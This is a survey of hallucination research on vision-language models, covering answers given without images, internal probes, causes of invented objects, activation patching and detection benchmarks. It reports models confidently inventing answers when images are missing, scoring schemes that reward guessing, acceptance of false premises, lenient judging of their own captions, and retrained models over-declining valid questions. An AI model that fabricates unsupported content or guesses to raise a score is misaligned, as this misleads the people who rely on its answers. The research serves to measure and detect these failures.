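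Strict instructions about the form of the answer can also make a model more likely to answer without an image. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer 88.8% of the time with strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time with looser ones. The rates for the earlier GPT-5.1 Thinking were 34.3% and 34.1%, so strict instructions made almost no difference. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instructions over declining to answer. That explains only part of its high rate, because it still made up answers to more than half the questions when the instructions left room to decline.

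A cleaner design avoids the false premise that the model received the missing input. Most of the tests in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) do this by also removing any withheld input from the task description.

Another test is to supply an image that doesn't help answer the question. The prompt's claim that there is an image is then true, and the image itself contradicts the question. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples with related, unrelated, and blank or noisy images. Rates of confident answers without relevant evidence ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%, so accepting a false claim that an image is attached cannot fully explain such answers. They reduced the rate to 7.5% by using a separate CLIP encoder to check whether the image fits the question and withholding the answer if it doesn't. This check catches a failed upload, but it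 doesn't show whether a model used an image that does fit.

Ordinary training may be the main cause. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that training examples pair each question with its own image, so the usual loss never covers how to respond when the image is missing or irrelevant. Extra training on such cases lowered the mirage rates of ten base models from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones came from wrong images of the right kind, such as someone else's X-ray. However, the extra training also made the models sometimes decline to answer questions about valid images.

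### Evidence from newer models

The Phantom-0 rates are for the generation of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and may not hold for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5. Newer models in a family don't always have lower rates, as GPT-5.2 shows.

Related tests suggest some improvement since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models were given tasks that need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, states that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs". The first result concerns a missing tool and the second concerns missing inputs in general, so they are only indirect evidence about missing images.

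### Looking for mirages when the image is present

Even a perfect test without images can't show how a model answers when it has one. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro rises from 47.9% to 76.0% with images, so the images affect many answers. On questions it gets right both with and without the image, it may still use the image when it has one and guess only when it doesn't. Ge and colleagues' visual information gain avoids part of this problem by measuring how much the real image improves the prediction of a known text. SAFE, covered in a later section, uses a word-by-word contrast.

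Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside the network for signs that the same behaviour occurs when the image is present. Nobody can directly observe whether an answer ignored the image, so they used a proxy. Each model answered every question with and without the image. If both responses gave the same answer and their word counts had a cosine similarity above 0.7, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like". If the model declined to answer without the image, they labelled it "non-mirage-like". They left out cases where the model invented an image but responded differently when given the real one.

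To keep the topic from giving away the label, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. They then formed pairs with the same image and nearly the same question, where one version led to a mirage-like response and the other didn't. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the network's internal vectors. One kind used the vectors from the run with the image, and another used the difference between the runs with and without it. A text baseline used only the words of the response. The table gives accuracies after training on the pairs, where chance is 50%.

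| Model and benchmark | Text baseline | Probe, with image | Probe, difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

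The probes beat the text baseline on every benchmark, though on some by only a few points. The high accuracies in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the mirage-like label requires similar responses with and without the image, and similar responses tend to produce similar internal vectors. A probe that receives the difference between the vectors with and without the image may be recovering the rule that produced the label.

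More fundamentally, the proxy can label an answer mirage-like even when the model read the kettle's colour correctly from the photograph, if its guess without the photograph was also "red" and the wording was similar. The non-mirage-like label depends only on what the model does without the image, so the probe may be predicting whether a question's wording makes the model decline when the image is missing. The text baseline cannot rule this out because it used the words of the responses, not the questions. The samples were also small, with 164 examples in the paired data for Ovis and 738 for Qwen.

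Ben-Levi and colleagues go on to suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist and answers from that. They expect the second kind when the text contains too little information, and they measure that information with the Prior Harnessing Index:

$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

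Here $a^*$ is the correct answer, $Q$ is the question and $Q_\emptyset$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the questions alone made the correct answer more likely. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the questions made the correct answer less likely. Because of this, and because the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, Ben-Levi and colleagues think the mirages on that dataset are mostly of the imagined-picture kind.

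Their other evidence is weaker. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD as having questions a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. But the figure for non-mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD was 99%, so nearly all questions in that benchmark need the image, whether or not the example is mirage-like. Training separate probes on questions that do and don't need the image didn't improve accuracy, though it should have if the two kinds of question produced different mirages. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to change the internal vectors that the probes identify and check whether the model's answers start to depend on the image.

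## Why models describe things that are not there

When a model mentions a microwave that is not in the example kitchen, the image tokens may contain too little information to show whether there is one. Or the tokens may contain that information but the language model may not use it, for example because its prior for "microwave" is strong enough to outweigh it. A better vision encoder would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

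### When the image tokens lack the information

Compression and shrinking can remove small details before the language model receives anything, as the drop in Gemma 4's scores with fewer image tokens showed. Further training can also make an encoder worse at some visual tasks. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, studied LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose developers further trained a SigLIP encoder together with the language model. The researchers read the answers to six visual tasks directly from the model's internal vectors instead of asking it questions. For example, they checked which image patches were most similar to the vector for a phrase.

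| Task | Original SigLIP | Further-trained encoder with connector | Best value vectors in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background | 27.3 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Finding a similar object in several images | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Marking an object from its class name | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Marking an object from a description | 61.7 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Matching points between two images | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
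| Following an object through a video | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

The original encoder did better than the further-trained one on all six tasks. The language model's layers recovered all of the loss on three tasks and only part of it on the other three. The middle column comes from vectors that have passed through the connector, so the connector may have caused some of the loss. The last column gives the best result from any attention head in any layer, which favours the language model.

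The image tokens may also contain the right information in a form that the language model cannot interpret. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that this mismatch causes many VLM errors and that larger models won't remove it. Their argument is easiest to follow for a connector that is a linear map $T$. If the image vector for a zebra is the sum of those for a horse and for stripes, then

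$$T(v_{\text{zebra}}) = T(v_{\text{horse}}) + T(v_{\text{stripes}})$$

so the same relation has to hold between the text vectors. Real vectors often break such rules. In one pair of COCO photographs, the images had a cosine similarity of 0.96 and their captions only 0.44. On analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", every text model found the right concept among its ten best guesses more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time.

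The analogy result mainly rules out an exact linear map from text to images, because the missing relations are on the image side, whereas a captioner needs a map from images to text. Most connectors are also MLPs, which aren't linear, and the language model's layers can transform the vectors further. More direct evidence comes from Gideoni and colleagues, who correctly predicted that a VLM would not recognise a concept missing from its image-text training data, even though its vision and language parts had each learned the concept separately.

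### Visual information that does not reach the answer

Liu and colleagues also looked for cases where the internal vectors give the right answer and the model's text does not. They used three tasks that they could pose as multiple-choice questions or solve from the vectors alone. In the art-style task, for example, the model chooses which of two pictures has the same style as a third. To solve it from the vectors, the researchers averaged the value vectors of each picture and chose whichever of the two had an average closer to the third's. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the overlaps they published.

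| Task | Chance | Model's answer correct | Value vectors correct | Vectors correct, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points | 25% | 36.0% | 41.0% | 7.5% |
| Art style | 50% | 53.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% |
| Visual similarity | 50% | 79.3% | 91.1% | 18.5% |

The art-style result is striking but easy to overinterpret. The model's accuracy was 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Random guessing would give wrong answers to about half of the questions that can be answered correctly from the vectors, or about 41% of all questions. The model probably didn't make the comparison that the researchers supplied to get answers from the vectors, rather than working out the answer and then failing to write it.

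These tasks also involve several pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about captions. Two results from earlier sections are more relevant. GPT-4o's captions missed many details that it could give when asked. When LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B were asked directly whether the objects they had invented were in the picture, they answered "no" for about half of them. The models seem to have had enough information to leave those objects out, although some of the "no" answers may have been guesses.

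Some of the image vectors that text positions attend to carry no information about the particular image. Across 1,000 COCO photographs, Liu and colleagues found key vectors in LLaVA-OneVision-7B that hardly changed from one picture to the next. When they stopped text positions from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, the model's POPE score rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Doing the same in early layers made the model much worse, so similar vectors seem to be useful there.

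### Co-occurrence and the reward for guessing

Objects co-occur if they appear in the same pictures more often than chance would predict. Suppose that three quarters of the training photographs with a stove also show a microwave. The odds of a microwave are then 3 to 1 before the model takes the rest of the picture into account. If $m$ stands for "there is a microwave" and $\mathbf{v}$ for the remaining visual evidence, Bayes' rule gives the odds afterwards:

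$$\frac{p(m \mid \mathbf{v})}{p(\text{not } m \mid \mathbf{v})} = \frac{p(m)}{p(\text{not } m)} \times \frac{p(\mathbf{v} \mid m)}{p(\mathbf{v} \mid \text{not } m)}$$

If the counter is clearly visible and empty, the last fraction might be 1/100, which lowers the odds to 3 to 100 and the probability of a microwave to about 3%. If the counter is dark and blurred, the fraction might be 1/2, which gives odds of 3 to 2 and a probability of 60%. All these figures are made up. No VLM explicitly does this calculation, but the next-token loss pushes a model in this direction, towards the frequencies in its training captions.

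The example shows why it is hard to attribute the error to the encoder or the prior alone. The prior is the same in both cases, but it produces an error only when the visual evidence is weak. Strictly speaking, the prior overrides the image only if the image tokens clearly show an empty counter and the model mentions a microwave anyway.

The absent fork in Rohrbach and colleagues' example and InstructBLIP's lower score on POPE's adversarial questions were earlier signs of an effect of co-occurrence.

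Scoring can add to the problem. Suppose a scorer gives 1 point for a correct detail, nothing for an omitted one and $-\lambda$ points for a wrong one. A model that is right about a detail with probability $c$ gains on average

$$c - \lambda(1-c)$$

by mentioning it, which is positive if $c > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. When $\lambda = 0$, mentioning the detail always pays, however unlikely it is. A penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile only above 50%, and a penalty of 3 only above 75%. The overall accuracy in CapProbe is a case of $\lambda = 0$, because a wrong answer and an omission both count as incorrect. If developers choose or train models by such a score, they favour models that guess.

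This argument explains errors about things the model is unsure of, but not why a model would invent an object that it would reject if asked about it. The direction of the effect also depends on the scorer, since a single overall score in the ClaimDiff-RL experiments led to shorter captions with more omissions.

### Attention and word position

Many papers attribute hallucination to a lack of attention to the image. On this account, a model writes "microwave" when the image contains none because it relies on the language prior without using the image. It should therefore put less attention on the image tokens when it writes that word than when it names an object that is present. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reported such a difference.

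Zohrabi and colleagues found the same average difference in captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 5,000 COCO images, but also found that it is misleading. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to come later than real ones. The table uses made-up figures for 100 real and 100 invented objects to show how these two facts can create a difference.

| Objects | Early in the caption | Image attention | Late in the caption | Image attention | Average image attention |
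|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Invented | 20 | 0.32 | 80 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Invented objects get slightly more attention than real ones both early and late in the caption, but their overall average is much lower because most of them come late, when attention is lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the actual captions, invented objects got at least as much attention as real ones at most word positions.

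LLaVA attends to the image more when it first mentions an object than when it mentions the object again. It repeats real objects more often than invented ones, which lowers the average attention for real objects and makes invented objects seem to attract more. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared.

Attention also differs between real and invented objects in its pattern across heads, which averaging over the network hides. For first mentions, average attention in the first ten layers was nearly the same for real and invented objects, and in the last ten layers it was sometimes higher for the invented ones. A classifier that received the attention of every head, along with the model's confidence and features such as word position (a useful clue covered in the next section), had an AUROC of 93.5%. AUROC is the chance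 that the classifier gives a randomly chosen real object a better score than a randomly chosen invented one. It fell to 82.8% when noise replaced the attention values.

### Masking the regions that a word attends to

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, also found that words for real and invented objects had similar total amounts of image attention in layers 20 to 27 of 32, where object words attended most to the picture. They used the same model with 500 COCO images. They didn't hold word position fixed, so their comparison is weaker evidence on this point than the HaloProbe analysis.

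They then used the logit lens to examine what the attended patches contain. The last step of a language model turns a vector into probabilities for words, and the logit lens applies that step to vectors from earlier layers. When LLaVA wrote "suitcase" about a real suitcase, the patches with the most attention decoded to tokens such as "suit" and "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it invented a cell phone, its attention was on a blurry patch of ground, which didn't decode to anything like a phone. This pattern has many exceptions. As a test for invented objects, it had a precision of 79% and a recall of 80%.

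To find out whether the attended patches caused the error, Wang and colleagues covered them up and had the model write the caption again. There were two outcomes:

- **The invented object disappears.** Wang and colleagues call this visual uncertainty. In one case, a round, ceramic-looking area led to "bowl", and in another, a dark, blurry rectangle led to "cell phone".
- **The invented object stays.** They call this contextual prior. The word's attention moves to other patches, and the logit lens often decodes these patches to the objects that are really there. The model still writes the invented word, as it might write "microwave" for a kitchen without one.

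In LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual uncertainty accounted for about twice as many hallucinated objects as contextual prior. This suggests that the usual explanation, that the model does not use the picture, applies to only a minority of them.

The 2:1 ratio probably overstates the share of errors that are purely visual. A model is more likely to describe a blurred patch as a bowl on a dining table than on a football field, so a prior can contribute to errors that disappear under masking. The labels come from CHAIR, so some of the "invented" objects may be real ones that the annotations lack. Masking such an object would remove the word, and the method would count a correct description as visual uncertainty. Any change to an image can also change the caption, so a word may disappear for reasons unrelated to what was masked. Masking random regions of the same size would show how often that happens.

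### Activation patching

Masking shows which part of the image matters. Activation patching shows which parts of the network matter, by copying internal vectors from one run of the model into another. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to 1,000 adversarial POPE questions in each of five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and two sizes of InternVL3. The procedure has three runs per question:

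1. In the clean run, the model answers with the real image, and a program stores the output of every component. A component is either the attention step of one layer or the small network that follows it.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds enough noise to the image tokens to bring accuracy down to chance.
3. In the patched run, the program repeats the corrupted run but restores one component's output from the clean run.

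Let $\Delta$ be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. The component's indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the question is "Is there a microwave in the image?" and the correct answer is "no". If $\Delta$ is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, restoring this component recovers 2 of the 5 points that the noise removed.

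Liu and colleagues compared these effects on questions that the model answered correctly and questions where it said "yes" to an absent object. In each model, between 26 and 48 components had clearly different effects on the two groups. Those with a larger effect on correct answers form what they call the visual grounding pathway, mostly in the middle and later layers. Those with a larger effect on wrong answers form the hallucination pathway, mostly in early layers and near both ends of the network. Components within a pathway largely duplicate each other, since restoring a whole pathway at once had, on average, about a third of the combined effect of restoring each component separately.

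The grounding pathway worked against the correct answer when the model hallucinated. When the model answered correctly, 61% to 83% of the pathway's component effects favoured the correct answer, compared with only 21% to 33% when it hallucinated. Liu and colleagues infer that the visual evidence is still present during hallucination, and that these components have come to represent the wrong answer. However, much of this reversal is expected, because the clean run also ends in the wrong answer when the model hallucinates. Restoring any component that carries that answer will therefore push the corrupted run towards it.

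Patching is also limited in what it can show about the three causes. The question is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so a bias that comes from its wording alone is present in both. Patching therefore mainly detects effects that come through the image tokens. If it finds components that push towards "microwave", they are probably responding to the visible stove and cups. This means a contextual prior can depend on the image as much as a correct description does.

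As a stronger test, Liu and colleagues weakened the hallucination pathway by multiplying the outputs of its components by 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model. On 400 other questions, the rate of false "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy dropped by at most 2 points. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen components in three of the models made errors slightly more common. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance in all five models.

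The 40% reduction in LLaVA-v1.6-7B was only a drop from 5% to 3%, or from about ten answers to six. The models may also have become more likely to miss objects that are present. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects and half about absent ones, so the 14-point drop in false "yes" answers that Llama-3.2-Vision showed would by itself raise accuracy by 7 points. If a model's accuracy rises by less than half the drop in its false "yes" answers, it must also be answering "no" more often about objects that are there.

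All of this evidence comes from yes/no questions rather than descriptions. The same intervention also reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three models, but in most models it hardly changed errors about attributes. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong attributes come more from imprecise visual features than from language priors. If so, a wrong attribute such as "blue kettle" and an invented object such as "a microwave" would have different causes and need different remedies.

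### Following a false premise in the text

Words in the input can also outweigh the picture. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions with a false premise, such as "What colour is the microwave?" for the example kitchen. Depending on the model, between 29% and 86% of answers about absent objects accepted the premise.

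This version of patching runs the model twice on the same image, once with the misleading question and once with a neutral one. Copying a single attention head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run shows whether that head pushes the model towards the false answer or away from it. In all five models, the total push towards the false answer was larger than the total push away from it, on average by a factor of 1.5. It was also spread over more heads. The five strongest heads accounted for 14% of the push towards the false answer but 27% of the push away from it.

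Switching off attention heads during normal use confirmed their roles. Switching off the heads that most strongly favour the false answer reduced errors from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3-8B and from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Switching off random heads changed little, and switching off the opposing heads increased errors. The heads that Jiang and colleagues had identified using questions about absent objects also affected answers to questions with false attributes and relations, so they seem to support a general tendency to accept what the text states.

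Even when a request such as "Describe this photo" contains no false premise, the model can introduce one by writing "microwave" when the photo shows none. The same heads could then make it add details about the microwave, which would be a mechanism for the snowball effect. This is a guess, because the experiments covered only premises in the user's question.

### Where errors fall in long captions

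The study by Hu and colleagues found more contradictions in the middle of captions and more vague text at the end, which shows how these causes might affect a description over its length. Six models described 198 images, and a judge model marked each claim from the human descriptions as supported, contradicted or missing in the generated caption. For supported and contradicted claims, it also quoted the caption passage that justified the label.

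Those quotations determine a label for every sentence of the caption:

- **Supported:** the sentence supports at least one reference claim.
- **Contradicted:** it supports none and contradicts at least one.
- **Generic:** it neither supports nor contradicts any.

Hu and colleagues divided each caption into quarters by number of sentences and gave more weight to sentences about visual details and relations. If $H_q$ is the contradicted share of quarter $q$ and $G_q$ the generic share, the two main results are

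$$D_{\text{mid}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(H_2+H_3) - H_1 = 0.101 \qquad D_{\text{tail}} = G_4 - G_1 = 0.178$$

on average across the six models. Both differences were positive in every model. The last two columns of the table leave out generic sentences and give the contradicted share of what remains, calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Contradicted, first quarter | Contradicted, middle half | Contradicted, last quarter | Generic, first quarter | Generic, last quarter | Contradicted without generic, first quarter | Contradicted without generic, last quarter |
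|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 44% | 52% | 42% | 7% | 21% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38% | 44% | 41% | 10% | 22% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36% | 45% | 35% | 9% | 32% | 40% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% | 40% | 38% | 11% | 20% | 38% | 48% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 33% | 42% | 42% | 10% | 21% | 37% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36% | 58% | 34% | 14% | 52% | 42% | 70% |

Among sentences that make a checkable statement, contradictions were more common at the end of captions than at the start in all six models. Three models had a low share of contradictions at the end when all sentences were counted, because the last quarter contains much more generic text, which can hardly be wrong. The position of errors is therefore better evidence for snowballing than it appears from the raw shares. It fits just as well with the simpler explanation that captions mention small details late, and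 the image tokens represent these poorly.

The shares of contradicted sentences are far higher than the per-claim error rates in earlier sections, partly because of how sentences are labeled. For example, a sentence counts as contradicted if one detail conflicts with the reference and four others are correct but missing from the reference. The shares are useful for comparing parts of a caption, but not as error rates.

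Checking against a reference can also miss invented objects, which is a more serious weakness for this section's subject. If the human description of the kitchen doesn't mention a microwave, an invented one doesn't contradict it. A sentence about the microwave alone would count as generic, and one that also mentioned the red kettle would count as supported. The peak in the middle therefore comes mostly from things the models described wrongly, and much less from objects they invented.

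Hu and colleagues had volunteers check some of the labels against the images. Of 150 sentences labeled as contradicted, 139 did conflict with the image, 3 were correct where the reference was wrong, and 8 were unclear. Correcting the three changed the average rise in the middle only from 0.101 to 0.099. Of about 100 generic sentences from the ends of Qwen3-VL-4B's captions, 88% were filler, 8% were correct details that the reference lacked, and 4% were false. The human descriptions had almost no contradictions or vague endings, but the claims came from those same descriptions, so this mainly shows that the procedure works as intended.

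Larger models also write vague endings. The generic share rose by 0.132 from the first to the last quarter of GPT-5.5's captions and by 0.124 in Gemini-3.1-Pro's, both smaller rises than the average for the six models. Hu and colleagues designed a training reward, PAGER, to correct both patterns, and a later section describes its results.

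## Detecting unsupported content in finished or unfinished captions

Unlike benchmarks with reference captions, a detector that needs no reference can check a caption of someone's own kitchen photograph for unsupported claims. Some detectors compare the finished caption with the image, usually using a second model. Others use numbers that the captioning model already computes while writing, such as the probability of each word. Detectors of this second kind need little extra computation and can flag an unsupported word, such as "microwave", before the sentence ends.

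### Why SHEEP includes human-written errors

Testing a detector requires texts in which people have marked the errors. SHEEP, the dataset behind the five error types, has 20,000 such texts, 5,000 each in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Mickus and colleagues took photographs and questions from two older datasets: HaloQuest, which has questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and VISaGE, which has pictures of unusual things such as three-legged cats. Five VLMs, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, wrote 18,400 of the texts. People wrote the other 1,600 and deliberately included errors. Three annotators then marked each text.

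Half of the model responses are a random sample. Misreadings and miscounts are rare in such a sample, so Gemma 3 preselected the other half from responses that seemed to contain a better mix of errors. However, it often flagged responses in which the annotators found nothing wrong. Human writers can produce whichever type of error is needed. They wrote 100 responses in each of the four languages. Software translated these into the other three languages, and people corrected the translations.

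Human-written errors also don't depend on any particular model. A detector developed on one model's captions may learn patterns specific to that model, and the model may soon be obsolete. Mickus and colleagues tuned the threshold of a detector that uses signals from LLaVA-NeXT. Tuning on human texts or another model's responses improved the results, but tuning on LLaVA-NeXT's own responses made them worse for every source of text.

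Deliberate errors might differ from real ones, so Mickus and colleagues had ten judge models label both kinds in all four languages. The judges' scores on human-written errors correlated with their scores on each VLM's responses at 0.71 to 0.92. Annotators agreed more on the human-written texts, which may also mean these errors are easier to recognise.

### SHROOM-Visions and detectors that ignore the image

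SHROOM-Visions 2026 was a competition that used SHEEP. Systems received an image, a question and a response, and had to estimate the probability that each character of the response was part of an error and identify the type of error. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), one team's report, gives the example "There are five apples and a banana" for a picture of three apples. Here "five" is a miscount and "a banana" is an invention.

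Vázquez and colleagues scored the entries in three ways. The first is the Spearman correlation between the system's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character, which compares only the order of the values. The second computes this correlation separately for each error type, so a system loses points for calling an invention a miscount. The third is the intersection over union (IoU), also used for boxes, between the characters the system marked and those at least one annotator marked.

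In the apple example, the annotators' spans contain 12 characters. If a system marks only "five apples", its span shares 4 characters with theirs, and together they cover 19, so the IoU is 0.21. Counted in whole words, the IoU would be 1/4, or 0.25. The choice of unit can matter much more. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, shows that the score for a single prediction ranges from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on how the benchmark defines a span and a match.

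Twenty-seven teams took part. The best averages over the four languages were 0.58 for correlation, 0.46 for correlation by error type and 0.51 for overlap. No system exceeded 0.61 on any measure in any language. The order of the leading teams is uncertain because resampling the test texts could put the English winner anywhere from first to tenth place.

A system that marked no errors would score 0.155 in English and about 0.255 in Chinese, because it gets a perfect score for every text in which the annotators found none. These baselines matter when judging the three teams whose detectors used only text. The table gives their correlations in English, along with those of three teams that used the image.

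| Team | Uses the image | All texts | Random model responses | Human-written errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | yes | 0.553 | 0.492 | 0.646 |
| vroom-vroom | yes | 0.533 | 0.440 | 0.684 |
| L1cache | no | 0.373 | 0.436 | 0.297 |
| SKstars | yes | 0.364 | 0.323 | 0.472 |
| USP | no | 0.346 | 0.338 | 0.373 |
| HalluciNauts | no | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0.285 |
| Nothing marked | no | 0.155 | 0.296 | 0.013 |

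L1cache did slightly better overall than SKstars, which combined two VLMs, one with 72 billion parameters. On random model responses, L1cache was only 0.06 behind the best team. A detector can apparently learn a lot from wording alone, for instance that models often go wrong when they interpret a scene's mood or purpose, but it can't tell from the wording whether a particular kitchen has a microwave.

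L1cache's scores on the two kinds of text are hard to compare, because a system that marks nothing scores far higher on the random responses than on the human-written errors. L1cache's gap to the best team is a better guide, and it grows to 0.39 on the human-written errors. The training data contained no human-written texts, as *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) notes, which may partly explain the wider gap. But every team had this limitation, and the three in the table that used the image all scored higher on the human-written errors than on the random responses.

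### HalDec-Bench and the errors of stronger captioners

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on ordinary detailed captions, whereas SHEEP's responses mostly answer pointed questions. It contains about 104,000 sentences, mostly from captions by a range of VLMs, and people judged each sentence against its image. About 16,800 contain an error. A detector receives one sentence with the image and rates how well they match, from 0 to 100.

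The benchmark reports AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a faulty sentence a higher suspicion score than a correct one. If two faulty sentences score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the faulty sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is then 5/6, or 83 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The table shows results for captions by four of the models, and each detector's average over eight models.

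| Detector | ShareGPT4V captions | GPT-4o captions | GPT-5 captions | Gemini-3-Pro captions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama-4, 400B | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235B | 81.9 | 65.5 | 57.6 | 54.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| TripletCLIP | 50.7 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

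Stronger captioners make fewer errors, but their errors are harder to detect. GPT-5 made an error in 6.5% of its sentences and ShareGPT4V in 26.6%, and every good detector did much worse on GPT-5's sentences than on ShareGPT4V's. None of the 21 detectors in the study scored above 62.2 on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on how words combine, performed close to chance throughout.

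Models also tend to overlook errors in captions they wrote themselves. Gemini-3-Pro was the best detector on average but performed nearly at chance on its own captions. All detectors did poorly on those captions, so GPT-4o is clearer evidence of this tendency. It rated its own faulty sentences as more correct than Llama-4's. Averaging the ratings of two different models usually improved detection, by up to 4.5 points, but made almost no difference on Gemini's captions.

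The detectors had two other weaknesses that matter for long descriptions. They gave higher ratings to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not those sentences were correct, even though they received each sentence by itself. Saito and colleagues suggest that this happens because opening sentences resemble the general overviews common in training data. The detectors were also poor at identifying wrong numbers and directions, such as which way an animal faces.

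Errors that researchers insert can make detectors look better than they are. GPT-5-mini scored 94.6 on the swapped objects in FOIL but 69.7 on GPT-4o's real errors.

### Finding and explaining the error

A low rating for a whole sentence doesn't show which word may be wrong. When Saito and colleagues told models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark it, the best one, Llama-4, found only 24.2% of the faulty segments. *ZINA* (Wada, 2026) proposes a task that also requires a correction. For example, if a caption wrongly mentions "several books", the system should mark "books", label it as an object error and suggest "containers and boxes".

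*GAVEL*, from June 2026, tests how well models explain the error in a caption sentence and draw a box around the part of the image that reveals it. Its test set has 5,606 sentences, most of them faulty ones from HalDec-Bench. GPT-5's explanations scored 70 out of 100, but only 17.4% of its boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the human box. Qwen3-VL-30B did better on boxes, with 22.8%, and worse on explanations, with 62. GPT-5 also graded the explanations, so its score may be too high.

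On the test set's error-free sentences, GPT-5 scored 58 and the much smaller InternVL3.5-8B scored 82, which suggests that GPT-5 more often reported errors that weren't there. InternVL scored only 30 to 54 on sentences with errors, so its advantage may just reflect a tendency to report no errors. Training on about 35,000 human-annotated sentences raised a base model's share of correct boxes from 12.1% to 30.2%, but, as with captions, the text improved little, with the score for explanations rising only from 54 to 58.

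### Signals available while the model writes

Running a large judge model on every caption takes time, and it checks the caption only after it is written. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, developed a small detector meant to run alongside a captioning model and estimate the probability that each token is wrong. To train it, they had GPT-4 insert errors into correct texts, which produced a dataset of about 156,000 texts with exact labels and no need for human annotators. They chose many of the errors to resemble those of real models, such as a "glass shelf" in a room with a glass window. Most of the errors were still inserted artificially, however, and the results on FOIL are a reason to test such a detector on real errors too.

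Other methods need no separate network. The simplest use the probabilities from which the program picks each word. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, give the two standard measures. The negative log-likelihood of the chosen token is the penalty that the next-token loss would give it. Entropy takes all possible next tokens $w$ into account:

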